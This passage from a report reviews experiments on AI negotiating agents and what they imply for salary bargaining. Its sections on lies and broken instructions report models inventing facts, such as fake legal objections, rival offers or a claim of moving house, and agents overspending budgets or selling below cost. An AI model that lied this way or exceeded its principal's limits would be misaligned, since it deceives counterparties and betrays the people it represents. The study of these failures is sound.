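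Across all 782 sales in the four markets, a seller with Opus got an estimated $2.68 more for the same item, and a buyer with Opus paid an estimated $2.45 less. Each effect is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. The effects nearly cancel, so if both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by an estimated 23 cents. On price alone, a better agent is therefore valuable mainly to someone whose counterparty doesn't have one. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose their own trading partners, so if Opus was better at finding good opportunities, these estimates overstate how well it haggled.

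A test of more models gave a similar result in simulated sales. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 100 products, from electronics to cars and real estate, and had agents haggle over a sample of 50. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller's agent saw the wholesale cost, which a language model had estimated, and only the buyer's agent knew the buyer's budget. The buyer's agent opened, and the two took turns for up to 30 rounds. Their instructions barred the seller's agent from selling below cost and the buyer's agent from going over budget.

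Nine models played both buyer and seller against one another and against themselves. OpenAI's o3 won the largest discounts as a buyer and resisted discounts best as a seller. The much older GPT-3.5 was weakest overall. In a separate comparison of six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, the larger versions got better prices in both roles.

Agents that negotiated good prices did not always make the most profit overall. o3 closed fewer deals than average at every budget level, and GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but completed few sales. GPT-4.1 made the highest total profit, 13.3 times that of GPT-3.5, with decent margins and a decent rate of agreement. An employer with thousands of applicants can judge an agent by its total results across all negotiations, but a worker with a single offer risks more by using an agent that often fails to reach a deal, even if it wins good wages when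 it succeeds.

The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's. Against a GPT-3.5 seller, the best and worst buyers were only 2.6 percentage points apart in the discounts they won. Against a GPT-3.5 buyer, the best and worst sellers were 14.9 points apart. But the seller was also the side that knew the cost, and its list price was the starting point for the talks, so the experiment does not separate the effect of selling from the effect of having the information. In hiring, the worker is the seller, but the employer usually names the first figure and knows more about pay, as the seller did here. The result therefore does not show whether workers or employers have more to gain from a good agent.

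To measure how much a weak agent loses, Zhu and colleagues compared how DeepSeek-R1, one of their strongest models, negotiated against itself and against GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models. When the seller was weak, the discount R1 obtained as a buyer grew by about 5% to 11%. The comparison covers only the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, so it leaves out negotiations in which a weak agent failed to reach one.

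Liang and Xu report gains as shares of the surplus, which are easier to relate to wages than discounts on a car are. In their supply-chain game, a buyer and a seller bargain over a quantity and a total payment. They paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini and tried each model in both roles. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus.

| | Seller uses GPT-5.2 | Seller uses GPT-5-mini |
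|---|---|---|
| Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | 41.9% |

The larger model, GPT-5.2, did better in either role and against either opponent. Most of its advantage as a seller seems to have come from holding out. On average, in mismatched pairs, GPT-5.2 took 2.46 rounds to settle as the seller and earned $931, while GPT-5-mini took 2.03 rounds and earned $680. These pairs always reached a deal and realized as much of the possible surplus as matched pairs did, so the smaller model's disadvantage would not show up in the agreement rate or the combined gains.

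In the running example, if an employer with GPT-5.2 took 52.3% of the $20,000 surplus from a worker with GPT-5-mini, the wage would be about $69,500. If the models were swapped, it would be about $73,000. These figures only convert the shares into dollars, and nobody has shown that the same models would divide a salary the same way.

### Where the ranking of models fails

Project Deal compared two models from one company. Liang and Xu also paired the top models of three companies: GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini-3-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. All 1,440 negotiations between models from different companies ended in agreement, but the terms varied widely. The next table again gives the buyer's share and includes each model's results against a copy of itself.

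| | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro buys | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max buys | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Liang and Xu call Gemini-3-Pro the strongest of the three because, against the other two companies' models, it averaged 66.7% of the surplus as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller. But those averages depend on the opponents. Gemini's average as a buyer includes its easy talks with Qwen, while Qwen's comes only from talks with the two tougher sellers. Against any given opponent, Qwen3-Max got the largest share of the three models as a buyer and the smallest as a seller.

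The same model can therefore be the best choice for one side and the worst for the other. If this carried over to hiring, where the employer is the buyer, Qwen3-Max would work well for an employer and badly for an applicant. General rankings of AI models would be little help to either of them.

The cause of these differences is unclear. Training probably contributes, but the study was not designed to isolate its effect. Gemini-3-Pro tended to open by claiming between 82% and 92% of the surplus, which worked well against models that answered with mild counteroffers. The wording of the task also matters. When the agents could exchange only numbers and no messages, the buyer's share in talks between two copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. An agent's tendency to favor one side depends at least partly on the conversation, so results from a wholesale negotiation may not predict how the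 same model would negotiate a salary.

These results are consistent with those of Project Deal, in which Opus beat Haiku. Among OpenAI's models, the more capable one also won, in both roles. Project Deal could not have revealed differences between companies' models because all its agents were Claude.

### Which instructions change the result

The experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether a worker who cannot get a better model can make up for it with better instructions.

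Some of the employees in Project Deal asked for a tough negotiator and others for a friendly one. One wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", since the other traders were coworkers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which people had asked for an aggressive agent. Buyers who had asked for one did not pay less, while sellers who had got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. Adjusting for the asking price reduced the sellers' gain to roughly $1, which could have been chance.

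The agents did follow their instructions. One employee asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy, and it stayed in character while bargaining the price of a bicycle from $75 to $65. The null result is still limited evidence, because the sample was small and people chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways. The estimated effect of aggressive instructions on the chance of a sale was about five percentage points, not much less than the seven points for Opus, but far more uncertain.

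The finding about asking prices may be more useful to a job seeker than the one about tone. Sellers who instructed their agents to ask for higher prices received more, though this may be partly because they had better things to sell. The finding still suggests that an applicant should give her agent a specific and ambitious salary target before she worries about its tone.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) compared the effects of an agent's model and its instructions in a more controlled way. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent onto a trading floor to negotiate deals. The company then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again had more influence on an agent's results than the instructions did.

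Liang and Xu came to nearly the opposite conclusion about one kind of instruction. They gave each agent a number for its patience, the quantity that sets the division in Rubinstein's theory. In the talks between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67% of the surplus when they were the patient side and about 26% when the seller was. Changing which side was patient thus made a difference of roughly 40 points, compared with 17 points for swapping the two models. In the running example, the 40-point difference would be the difference between a wage of $66,600 and one of $74,800.

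They also calculate that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in how agents divided the surplus, and the capability of the models for only 8%. But all the factors in the calculation together explained about 15% of the variation, so patience explained about 14% of the total. The calculation also used only negotiations between two copies of the same model, so neither side had the better agent. The 8% therefore reflects whether two strong agents split the surplus differently from two weak ones, and does not measure what a worker loses by facing a stronger agent than her own.

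The talks between different models are better evidence, and patience had the larger effect there as well. This matters because an applicant who needs a salary by the end of the month can simply tell her agent to bargain as if she could wait a year. But in the experiment both agents knew both numbers and had no reason to doubt them. An employer's agent would have to judge an applicant's patience from her agent's behavior, and it might know from her application that she was out of work. If her agent did hold out, she would also face the real consequences of any delay. The effect in an actual negotiation is probably smaller than 40 points, but still worth having.

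An MIT contest in which people designed agents to negotiate with one another supports the same conclusion. Liang and Xu report that it involved 286 prompt writers and 182,812 negotiations, and that the writers' strategies were a central driver of the results. Agents with a warm manner tended to do better, which fits with how little aggression gained in Project Deal. Because the contestants were trying to win, while Anthropic's employees had only described their wishes in a short interview, a contest of this kind is likely to produce more effective instructions, and more damaging ones, than Project Deal.

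Differences in the agents' instructions may explain much of the disagreement. Telling an agent to be tough changed little, while changing a figure it bargained with, such as its asking price or its patience, was associated with larger differences in the result.

### What the agents know and fail to use

An agent also has to know what its principal wants. In Project Swap, each participant ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared the ranking with the one the person's agent would have given. The agents agreed with their principals about which of two books was better for 61% of the pairs. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but guessing would have produced 50%. It found that the trading floors fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their principals, and much less because they traded badly.

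An agent's ignorance of a worker's preferences could matter as much as the quality of the model. Suppose she values working from home two days a week at $5,000 a year, and the employer offers $3,000 more if she comes in every day. An agent that has misjudged her preferences would accept and leave her $2,000 worse off, even if it haggled skillfully. Salary, hours, location, title and start date can be compared in ten pairs, and an agent as accurate as those in Project Swap would misjudge about four of them. A worker can spend longer than five minutes briefing an agent about her next job. A slightly longer interview might have kept one employee in Project Deal from acquiring a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

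Giving an agent more information can also hurt the person it represents. In the simulated sales, Zhu and colleagues gave buyers' agents five different budgets for the same products, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. Although all the agents were told to get the lowest price they could, those with larger budgets gave in sooner and won much smaller discounts. A worker who tells her agent her true reservation wage may likewise end up with less than if she had overstated it, even if the employer never learns the number. Giving the agent a separate target and using her true minimum only for a final check might avoid this without the risk that an overstated minimum loses her a job she wanted, but none of these experiments tested that approach.

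Knowing the other side's position should be a great advantage, as the earlier table of wage offers showed. Some agents in the MIT competition tried to get their counterparties to disclose private information. But the supply-chain game shows that an agent can have such information and still use it poorly.

Liang and Xu told every agent the seller's costs, the retail price and both sides' patience. The only secret was whether the buyer expected high or low demand. In theory, a seller who moves first should make an offer that the two kinds of buyer would answer differently, so that the reply reveals which kind the buyer is. The sellers' agents instead opened with an order of about 60 units on average, halfway between the typical high and low demand. A buyer with high demand can sometimes profit by pretending that demand is low. The buyers' agents tried this, but they did it least when the buyer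 was impatient, which is when the theory says they should do it most. The agents often identified the right considerations in their written reasoning, but then made offers that followed a simpler rule of thumb.

All nine models tended toward an even split, which also led agents to pass up clear advantages. When the seller was much more patient, theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13% of the surplus, but the buyers' agents got 40%. When the buyer was much more patient, they got 71% instead of the predicted 91%.

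An agent's habit of settling near the middle protects the weaker side. An employer's agent might accurately estimate that a worker would accept $60,000 and still move toward $70,000 because that is near the middle. But workers can't count on this habit, because an employer could instruct its agent not to make such concessions, or use a pay-setting algorithm to compute the offer from the estimate and the language model only to present it.

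### Deals that the principal had ruled out

Agents can also lose money for their principals without being outbargained. Zhu and colleagues found buyers' agents that spent more than their budgets, sellers' agents that sold below cost, and buyers' agents that offered more than the retail price, which they could see. Other agents kept negotiating without ever reaching a deal. The lowest budget in the experiment was a useful test because it was below the seller's cost. No price could satisfy both sides' instructions, so the only correct result was no sale.

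Some of these failures are disappearing. Liang and Xu traced nearly all the money-losing contracts in the supply-chain game to two older models that do not work through a problem before answering. One side lost money in 36.2% of the deals with GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% of those with Qwen2.5-14B. The rate was 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, an older model that does reason first, and zero for the strongest models.

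In 79% of the cases the buyer had paid more than the goods would bring in, and in the rest the seller had charged less than they cost. A seller could check a contract with simple arithmetic, but a buyer had to estimate uncertain revenue. For an agent representing a worker, a plain salary offer is easy to check, since ordinary software can compare $58,000 with a minimum of $60,000 and block the deal. If the offer is $52,000 plus a bonus that depends on next year's sales, someone has to estimate what the bonus is worth, and a weak model may get it wrong.

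More capable models can still cause trouble by making things up. In Project Deal, two agents had a long exchange about lending out a dog for a day, and one apologized for its slow reply, falsely claiming that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating the way people write online. The outing went ahead and nobody minded the false claim, but an applicant could lose the job if her agent invented a rival offer or a detail of her work history.

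### Whether the losing side notices

In the Project Deal survey, employees ranked the bundles of items their agents had bought and sold in each of the four markets. Of the 28 respondents who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 ranked the Haiku bundle higher. If the model had made no difference to their preferences, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a third of the time.

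They also rated each deal for fairness on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but that difference could also be due to chance. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent got worse deals and did not seem to notice.

The fairness ratings support this better than the rankings do. With only 28 people, the rankings can't distinguish indifference from a real preference that two in three people share. The bundles also contained different things, so someone could reasonably prefer a Haiku bundle with a good book in it to an Opus bundle that had cost a few dollars less. Some people may well have seen the difference in price and not cared.

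A loss of $3,000 a year in wages matters much more to most people than a loss of $3 on a used book, so a worker has more reason to look for it. But the employees in the experiment could compare four versions of the same week side by side, while a worker sees only the offer her own agent obtained. She would need to know what her colleagues earn, or what a better agent would have won from the same employer, to tell that anything had gone wrong. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor way for a company that sells negotiating agents to find out whether the agents bargain well.

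### What goods markets leave out

Negotiators lost little by walking away in all these experiments. An employee who failed to sell a bag of ping-pong balls kept it, and Liang and Xu set both sides' outside options to zero so that they could study the bargaining by itself. In hiring, outside options are often very unequal. Holding out for an extra round, as GPT-5.2 did, is a good strategy when the other side is sure to reply. It is riskier for a job applicant when the employer has another candidate, and an agent that learned to hold out in a goods market could lose her the offer.

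The effect sizes in Project Deal don't carry over to salaries either. An advantage worth about 13% of the price would come to some $9,400 on a salary of $70,000, nearly half of the whole bargaining zone in the running example. A firm with a pay scale and five people already doing the same job has much less room to haggle than the buyer and seller of a broken bicycle, because few people know what a broken bicycle is worth. The shares of the surplus in the supply-chain game are a better basis for comparison, but they come from simulations in which no principal stood to gain or lose.

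A ruby also stays the same whatever it sells for, but a worker who discovers that she accepted too little may work less hard or look for another job. Replacing her could cost the employer more than its agent saved. The experiments end when the agents agree, so an agent that takes the last few thousand dollars always looks successful, whereas an employer would have to count these later effects.

The markets also let both sides haggle, which a worker facing posted pay cannot do. The sides in Project Deal differed only in which model they had, so the results cannot show how much more an employer would gain from also having better data.

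Newer models have replaced all the leading ones tested here. Latent Space's *Claude Code's Next Era* (2026) lists Opus 5 among Anthropic's July releases and Opus 5.5 among those that followed by the end of September, while the models in the simulated sales are older than Opus 4.5. Cruder errors will probably matter less with newer models, since the strongest models in the supply-chain game had already stopped accepting contracts that lost money. But the advantage of stronger models over weaker ones may not shrink, because GPT-5.2 still took more of the surplus than GPT-5-mini even though both avoided nearly all such contracts. It is harder to predict whether a particular company's future models will favor buyers or sellers. When Qwen models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's share was 53% for the oldest version and 91% for the newest flagship, so a buyer or seller who chose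 a model based on last year's results could badly misjudge how this year's version bargains.

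## Experiments in which people bargain with, through or against AI

In most salary talks, a person still reads the offer and decides how to answer it. So the effect of an AI depends on how people use its help and how they react to an AI on the other side. Experiments in which AI agents bargain only with each other cannot show this.

### When only one side has help

In *When AI Joins the Table*, the closest test of a one-sided capability gap, Yadvinder Singh Rana had 120 senior executives negotiate simulated business deals with AI help for the buyer, the seller, both or neither. The AI never wrote to the other side. Executives took a 2.5-hour course in negotiating with AI help, then spent an hour using the AI to work out what the other side might want, rehearse the talks and prepare answers to likely objections. The negotiation lasted 35 minutes, and they could consult the AI during one three-minute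 break. A worker who asks ChatGPT about a job offer the evening before she discusses it has similar help.

In *The Future of Negotiation*, a podcast episode from AI meets Negotiation Expertise with a written summary, Rana reports that when only one side had AI, buyers who had it gained 48.2% more than their counterparts, and sellers who had it gained 40.6% more. When both sides had AI, their joint gains were 84.4% higher than in negotiations without it, and buyers' and sellers' gains differed by only 2.2%.

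The one-sided figures compare two people in the same negotiation, so they don't show whether the unaided person lost anything. Suppose two executives would each gain $100,000 if neither had AI. If a buyer with AI gains $148,200 and the seller still gains $100,000, the buyer is about 48% ahead and the seller has lost nothing. If the buyer gains $119,400 and the seller $80,600, the buyer is again about 48% ahead, but the extra $19,400 came from the seller. This difference would matter a great deal to a worker without an agent. To find out which happened, researchers would have to compare the unaided side's gains with those of people in negotiations where nobody had AI.

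The same ratios, applied to the $20,000 surplus in the running example, would give a wage of about $68,100 if only the employer had AI and about $71,700 if only the worker did.

The 84.4% figure compares negotiations with AI to negotiations without it, but it cannot apply to haggling over a wage alone, where the surplus is fixed. It also implies that the executives without AI did poorly, since they found only 54% of the possible gains even if the pairs with AI found all of them. In a job-offer exercise described below, trained students found 87% without AI, so AI could have improved their result by only about 14%. Such gains can also come from a neutral AI, which proposes improvements to both sides in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026).

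Rana's summary is hard to check because it gives percentages without the average gains behind them, the number of pairs in each condition or any margins of error. If Rana divided 60 pairs evenly among the four conditions, each had 15, and a few unusual deals could change the percentages considerably. The episode is also inconsistent about how the gains arose. Its written description attributes them to deals made "despite decreased information sharing", but a summary of the paper that Rana had Claude write reports a 28.7% increase in sharing, as does the paper's abstract.

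Rana also has a commercial interest in the subject. The episode promotes Rana's negotiation website, and AI meets Negotiation Expertise's *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)* mentions workflow systems Rana developed for sales and procurement teams. An hour of well-directed preparation plausibly helps a negotiator, but the exact percentages deserve little weight until other researchers can examine the data.

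### Trained students against a frontier agent

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had students bargain by text with OpenAI's GPT-5 for up to six rounds. The students were finishing a negotiation course at an elite US business school.

In the first exercise, the student was selling a property and GPT-5 was buying it. They negotiated only the price, and the surplus was always $200,000. In the 68 deals the researchers analyzed, the students got 39.7% of the surplus on average and GPT-5 got 60.3%. An employer who took 60.3% of the surplus in the running example would pay about $67,900.

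The students were always the sellers, so some of GPT-5's advantage may have come from being the buyer. No pairs of students negotiated the same sale for comparison. The rewards may also have encouraged students to settle, because completing a deal at any price entered them in a $200 prize draw. However, they also received individual feedback and had to analyze their performance in an assignment, which may have given them some reason to bargain for a better price.

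In the second exercise, students negotiated a job offer with seven terms against GPT-5, and the researchers randomly assigned each student to be the recruiter or the candidate. The students had just had a lesson on trading one term for another, and GPT-5 used added software that tracked the offers and planned its next move. In 40 deals, the students averaged 53.8% of the surplus, though their true average could plausibly be from 44.5% to 62.9%. On a surplus of $20,000, that range is $8,900 to about $12,600. The experiment was large enough to detect a moderate advantage for either side, but not a small one.

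This is encouraging for workers because the exercise resembles a real job offer more closely than a property sale does. But the students had a semester of training, which most applicants lack. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which trained students did better than untrained ones and about as well as professionals. The exercises also differed in too many ways to show that the extra lesson closed the gap.

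In another job-offer exercise, 23 pairs of students realized 87.4% of the possible joint gains. Two copies of GPT-5 realized 96.0%, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 realized 80.0%. The added software raised Opus to 90.3% but barely changed GPT-5's result. A worker who cannot get the best model might make up part of the difference by using better software with a weaker model. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), an earlier comparison of people with four models, concluded that better models were no better at negotiating. The large differences between models in these newer tests make that conclusion hard to defend.

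### Lies and broken instructions

An agent can get a good wage by methods its principal would not approve of. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 look for lies in thousands of negotiations between AI models by comparing each message with the facts in the sender's instructions. An invented objection from the legal department or a false statement about the sender's outside option counted as a lie, but a vague remark that the budget was tight did not.

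Gemini-3-Pro averaged about 40 lies per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 about 34, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 32 and Grok-4 11. Lying was often more common when only price was at stake. Sonnet's rate was 23 per 100 messages in talks over several terms and 50 in talks over price alone, perhaps because arguments about price rest on costs, deadlines and rival quotes that the other side cannot check. Negotiators can make similar uncheckable claims in salary talks.

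In negotiations over several terms, models that lied more than their opponents got slightly more of the surplus. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference between the two sides' lie rates was associated with a share 1.9 percentage points larger. In the running example, that is about $370, and an applicant who lied to get it would risk losing the job.

These rates are approximate because eight AI judges agreed only weakly about what was a lie. GPT-5's counts correlated at 0.76 with the average of two human readers, whose own counts correlated at 0.64 with each other. The difference between 40 and 11 is probably real, but the one between 34 and 32 may not be. All the rates come from models bargaining with one another, so the same models might lie more or less to a person.

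The models usually obeyed the most important instruction, to refuse any deal worse than walking away. The worst of them complied 95% of the time. But the researchers had already removed the models most likely to fail, using a test in which no acceptable deal existed and a model had to walk away all six times. Of 232 models that responded reliably, 83 failed. A worker or small firm that picks a model without such a test could easily end up with one that accepts deals it should refuse.

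Some of the remaining models also miscalculated what their deals were worth. GPT-4.1 correctly calculated the value of its final agreement only 5.4% of the time, compared with 100% for GPT-5.2. The two Claude models gave the final terms in the wrong format about a third of the time, often because they added an explanation to an otherwise correct answer. A person would ignore the extra text, but it could stop software from recording the contract.

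### How people treat an AI on the other side

A worker may negotiate differently with an employer's AI agent than with a human recruiter. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) tested this in Osaka with 78 participants, 26 in each of three conditions. In the first, participants bargained with each other. In the second, they bargained with GPT-5.4, and the points it earned were worth nothing to anyone. In the third, they bargained with GPT-5.4 under a rule that could pay its earnings to another participant.

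In each round, two players divided 100 points in a version of Rubinstein's alternating-offers game that stopped after three offers. If a player refused the last offer, both got nothing. Each delay multiplied the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

If both players cared only about points, the first could keep all 100 in the last stage, which would be worth 36 to them after two delays. In the middle stage, the second player would therefore have to offer 60 points, worth 36 to the first player after one delay. The second player would keep the other 40, worth 16 to them after the same delay, so they would accept an opening offer of 16.

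People rarely offered so little. Their opening offers averaged 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to the AI. The 3.5-point difference would be worth $700 on a surplus of $20,000. The average offer to the AI was almost the same, at 38.3 points, when its earnings could go to a human.

People accepted offers below 50 points about as often from an AI (86.0%) as from other people (85.3%). They accepted 97.6% when the AI's earnings could go to another participant.

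That third condition is the closest to hiring, because an employer benefits from whatever its agent saves. Workers may accept an agent's low offers more readily if they feel that refusing harms someone, but they may mind reducing a company's profits less than reducing a fellow student's pay. Fu and colleagues also told participants only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings and left them to infer the effect on others. Many participants said the rule had not strongly affected their decisions. The 97.6% is also weaker evidence than the number of offers suggests, because all 126 answers behind it came from 26 people.

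Low bidders normally have reason to be careful, because a low offer can cause resentment. When the AI had no human beneficiary, every participant who rejected its opening offer made a counteroffer worth less to themselves than the offer they had refused. But people who bargained with the AI reported less anger and disappointment than those who bargained with people, and in the last five rounds they were more willing to accept an unfair offer from the AI than from a person. If workers react the same way, an employer could make a low offer through an agent with less risk of an angry refusal. The experiment does not show how low that offer could be, because GPT-5.4 opened with exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 cases.

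Workers could gain when they make the first offer. Participants who moved first averaged 56.3 points against the AI with no human beneficiary, compared with 51.4 against people. The AI accepted most offers below 50 and made generous counteroffers when it refused, but an employer could instruct its agent to be much tougher.

Workers may also trust an AI's numbers too much. Fu and colleagues cite Shen and Jin (2024), who found that people bargaining as consumers adjusted their counteroffers less against an algorithm because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was stronger among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds. A worker who assumes that an AI agent's $64,000 offer reflects the market might not ask for $70,000, even if the employer meant it only as an opening bid.

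### The cost of sending an agent

A worker who bargains through an AI agent may also face prejudice against AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, measured the effect of the AI label alone. They had 2,234 US participants divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two players could agree on a split and leave out the third. The screen labeled each opponent as human or AI, but all of them were human.

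In mixed groups, players labeled AI earned about 18% less per round. When players labeled human faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the supposed human and 2.4 to the supposed AI. The AI label also made players somewhat more likely to be left out of deals, but about 71% of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined.

The gap was similar whether the instructions described the AI as independent (£0.160 per round) or as acting for a human (£0.148), although the experiment could not entirely rule out a modest effect of the description. This fits the Osaka result that people did not raise their offers when another person stood to benefit. The gap also showed little sign of fading over ten rounds.

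A recruiter with two good finalists can similarly choose whom to make a deal with, and might be less generous to the one who sent an AI. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed, with some studies finding that people negotiate with AI much as they do with each other. An 18% penalty in an online game is therefore a reason for caution, but it shouldn't be treated as a forecast. The penalty might also disappear if the employer's own agent handled the negotiation.

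### Advisers, coaches and delegates

*Choose Your Agent*, by Zhu and colleagues (not the team that tested GPT-5 on students), studied what happens when people can choose how much to rely on an AI. Its 243 participants traded colored chips in groups of three, and each player valued the colors differently. Everyone played one game with access to an AI adviser, one with a coach and one with a delegate, all running on Gemini-2.5-Flash. Players decided each turn whether to use the AI, and the others in their group could not see their choice.

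Groups in an earlier experiment without AI had realized 53.7% of the possible gains. Access to a delegate added 8.4 percentage points, a coach 2.6 and an adviser 0.6. The increase from the delegate was statistically significant on its own, but not after a correction for testing three roles. For an individual, access to a delegate added 2.8 percentage points, or about 4.3 after adjusting for the roughly one-third of players who never used it to make an offer. These individual increases were not statistically significant either.

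People nevertheless preferred the adviser to the delegate by more than two to one. Another 15% preferred the coach, and 21% preferred no AI. Those who chose the adviser often mentioned keeping control.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the adviser's poor results to players weakening its suggestions. Players edited 29% of the offers they requested from it, more often making the trade smaller than larger. The coach had even less influence. Only 30.5% of its users changed an offer after getting feedback, and players kept their original decision to accept or reject an offer 96% of the time.

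The trade data only partly support this explanation. Accepted offers that players made with AI help were about as common with the adviser as with the delegate, and they created almost as much joint value (3.20 per trade, compared with 3.29). Most of the difference came from offers that players made by hand, which created 2.68 per trade in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. Time pressure may have contributed, because the AI took about 11 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, and players with an adviser or coach then had to read its answer and decide. A worker with two days to answer an offer would not have that problem.

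Players who had access to an AI delegate but never used it for an offer did at least as well as those who did. They earned 21.8% of the possible gains, compared with 20.1% for users and 17.9% for players in the groups without AI. Other players' agents apparently did not exploit them. However, better bargainers may have been more likely to decline the help, and the increase over the groups without AI could be due to chance. The game also offered many trades that suited both sides, unlike a negotiation over wages alone.

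### What changes when a job is at stake

Refusing an offer costs much more in hiring than in these experiments. In Osaka, a participant who turned down 40 points risked ¥1,600, with a one-in-ten chance that the round would count for payment. A worker who turns down $64,000 might lose months of income, so she is probably less likely than the participants to refuse a low offer out of pride. An employer's agent that accounts for this could bargain harder with her.

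*Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) notes that fear and low confidence often prevent workers from carrying out their negotiation strategies. If people scale back an adviser's suggestions when only chips are at stake, a worker whose adviser recommends asking for $75,000 may well ask for only $68,000. A delegate would make the request for her, but she would still bear the consequences if the employer withdrew the offer.

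Job offers in laboratory experiments rarely include this danger. In the hiring scenario of *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026), for example, the candidate already has the offer and discusses only the final salary and start date with an AI hiring manager.

Like the goods markets, these experiments end before any harm to a working relationship could appear. There are signs of a trade-off in the negotiations between AI models, where the models that an AI judge rated as better partners for repeat business took a slightly smaller share of the surplus.

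A worker may not know she is dealing with an AI. The Osaka participants knew which model they faced, but most people in Greenhouse's survey who had been through an AI interview said they had no clear warning. If a worker mistakes an agent for a human recruiter, the Osaka results suggest she would ask for slightly less when she makes the first offer. An employer could therefore gain by not disclosing its agent, though the worker might also be angrier about a low offer she believed came from a person.

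The same reasoning favors using AI as the worker's adviser rather than her delegate. If she writes the messages herself, they carry no AI label, so she avoids the penalty that Godazgar and colleagues found. She may give up some of the gains a delegate could have won, but she would have trouble telling, just as people with weaker agents in Project Deal did not seem to notice their losses.

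## Trials and simulations of pay information and AI advice for workers

Knowing that employers expect counteroffers, or what other people in the job earn, might help a worker who faces a better-equipped employer almost as much as having her own negotiating agent. In field trials, a single page of encouragement helped more people get a better offer, while expert coaching had no clear effect. Pay information has had more mixed results because employers respond to it too, and AI advice can be biased in ways its users are unlikely to notice.

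### Encouragement and coaching

Cullen and colleagues ran their trials with levels.fyi, a website where people look up pay at tech companies. When an offer improved, it rose by an average of 13.9%, or $34,817 a year.

In the first trial, 2,435 job seekers completed a survey, and 1,336 of them later reported at least one job offer. A random half of the participants saw an extra screen urging them to negotiate. They read that 42% of people negotiate their offers and 85% of those succeed, that companies expect negotiation, and that they shouldn't feel guilty about it. A separate random half could buy three months of one-on-one negotiation coaching for $250 instead of the usual $1,250 or $2,450. The coaches helped clients plan their approach and draft emails, much as an AI adviser might.

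Encouragement raised the share of people who tried to negotiate from 53.7% to 61.0%, and the share who got a better offer from 30.3% to 36.8%. The paper reports the second increase as both 6.5 and 5.7 percentage points, so 89% or 78% of the extra attempts seem to have succeeded. Both rates are oddly high, since only 48% of the people who negotiated without any treatment succeeded. The screen may also have emboldened people who would have negotiated anyway, or the estimates may be imprecise.

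The 85% success rate on the screen came from a 2022 survey by the investment firm Fidelity and was far too optimistic for this market. Some participants probably had a realistic view of their chances and revised it upward. The encouragement helped participants on average, but an AI adviser that quoted the same figure to everyone would mislead many of them about their chances.

Only 2.9% of people with the discount bought the coaching, compared with 1.1% of those without, so the first trial provided little evidence about the coaching's effects. For a second trial, Cullen and colleagues recruited 1,586 people through the coaching service's own web page. The discount raised use of the service from 12.2% to 36.2%, but it raised the share of people who tried to negotiate by only 1.4 percentage points and the share who got better offers by 1.7, and both increases could be due to chance. Most people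 who wanted a coach would have negotiated without one. Most of the 117 academic experts who forecast the results had expected coaching to do more than encouragement.

Coaching may still help people who already intend to negotiate. The 1.7 points are an average over everyone with the discount, but only about a quarter of them used a coach because of it. For that quarter, the figure implies that coaching raised the chance of a better offer by about 7 points, with a wide margin of error. A free chatbot would also attract many people who wouldn't pay $250 for a coach. The trials suggest that hesitant applicants mainly need to hear that they can ask, and even a weak AI model can tell them that. But the applicants in the trials could already look up detailed pay data on levels.fyi. An applicant for a warehouse job may need that kind of data as much as the encouragement.

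Both treatments appeared to help women more than men. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points, using the second trial for coaching.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement: tried to negotiate | +5.7 | +16.8 |
| Encouragement: got a better offer | +3.7 | +15.2 |
| Coaching discount: tried to negotiate | −0.2 | +9.9 |
| Coaching discount: got a better offer | −1.2 | +12.5 |

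Women made up only a fifth of the first trial and a quarter of the second. Encouragement had statistically significant effects on women, but coaching did not, and the differences in effects between men and women could be due to chance. Women had more to gain, because their initial offers were 5.9% lower than men's for the same position at the same company.

### When asking is a mistake

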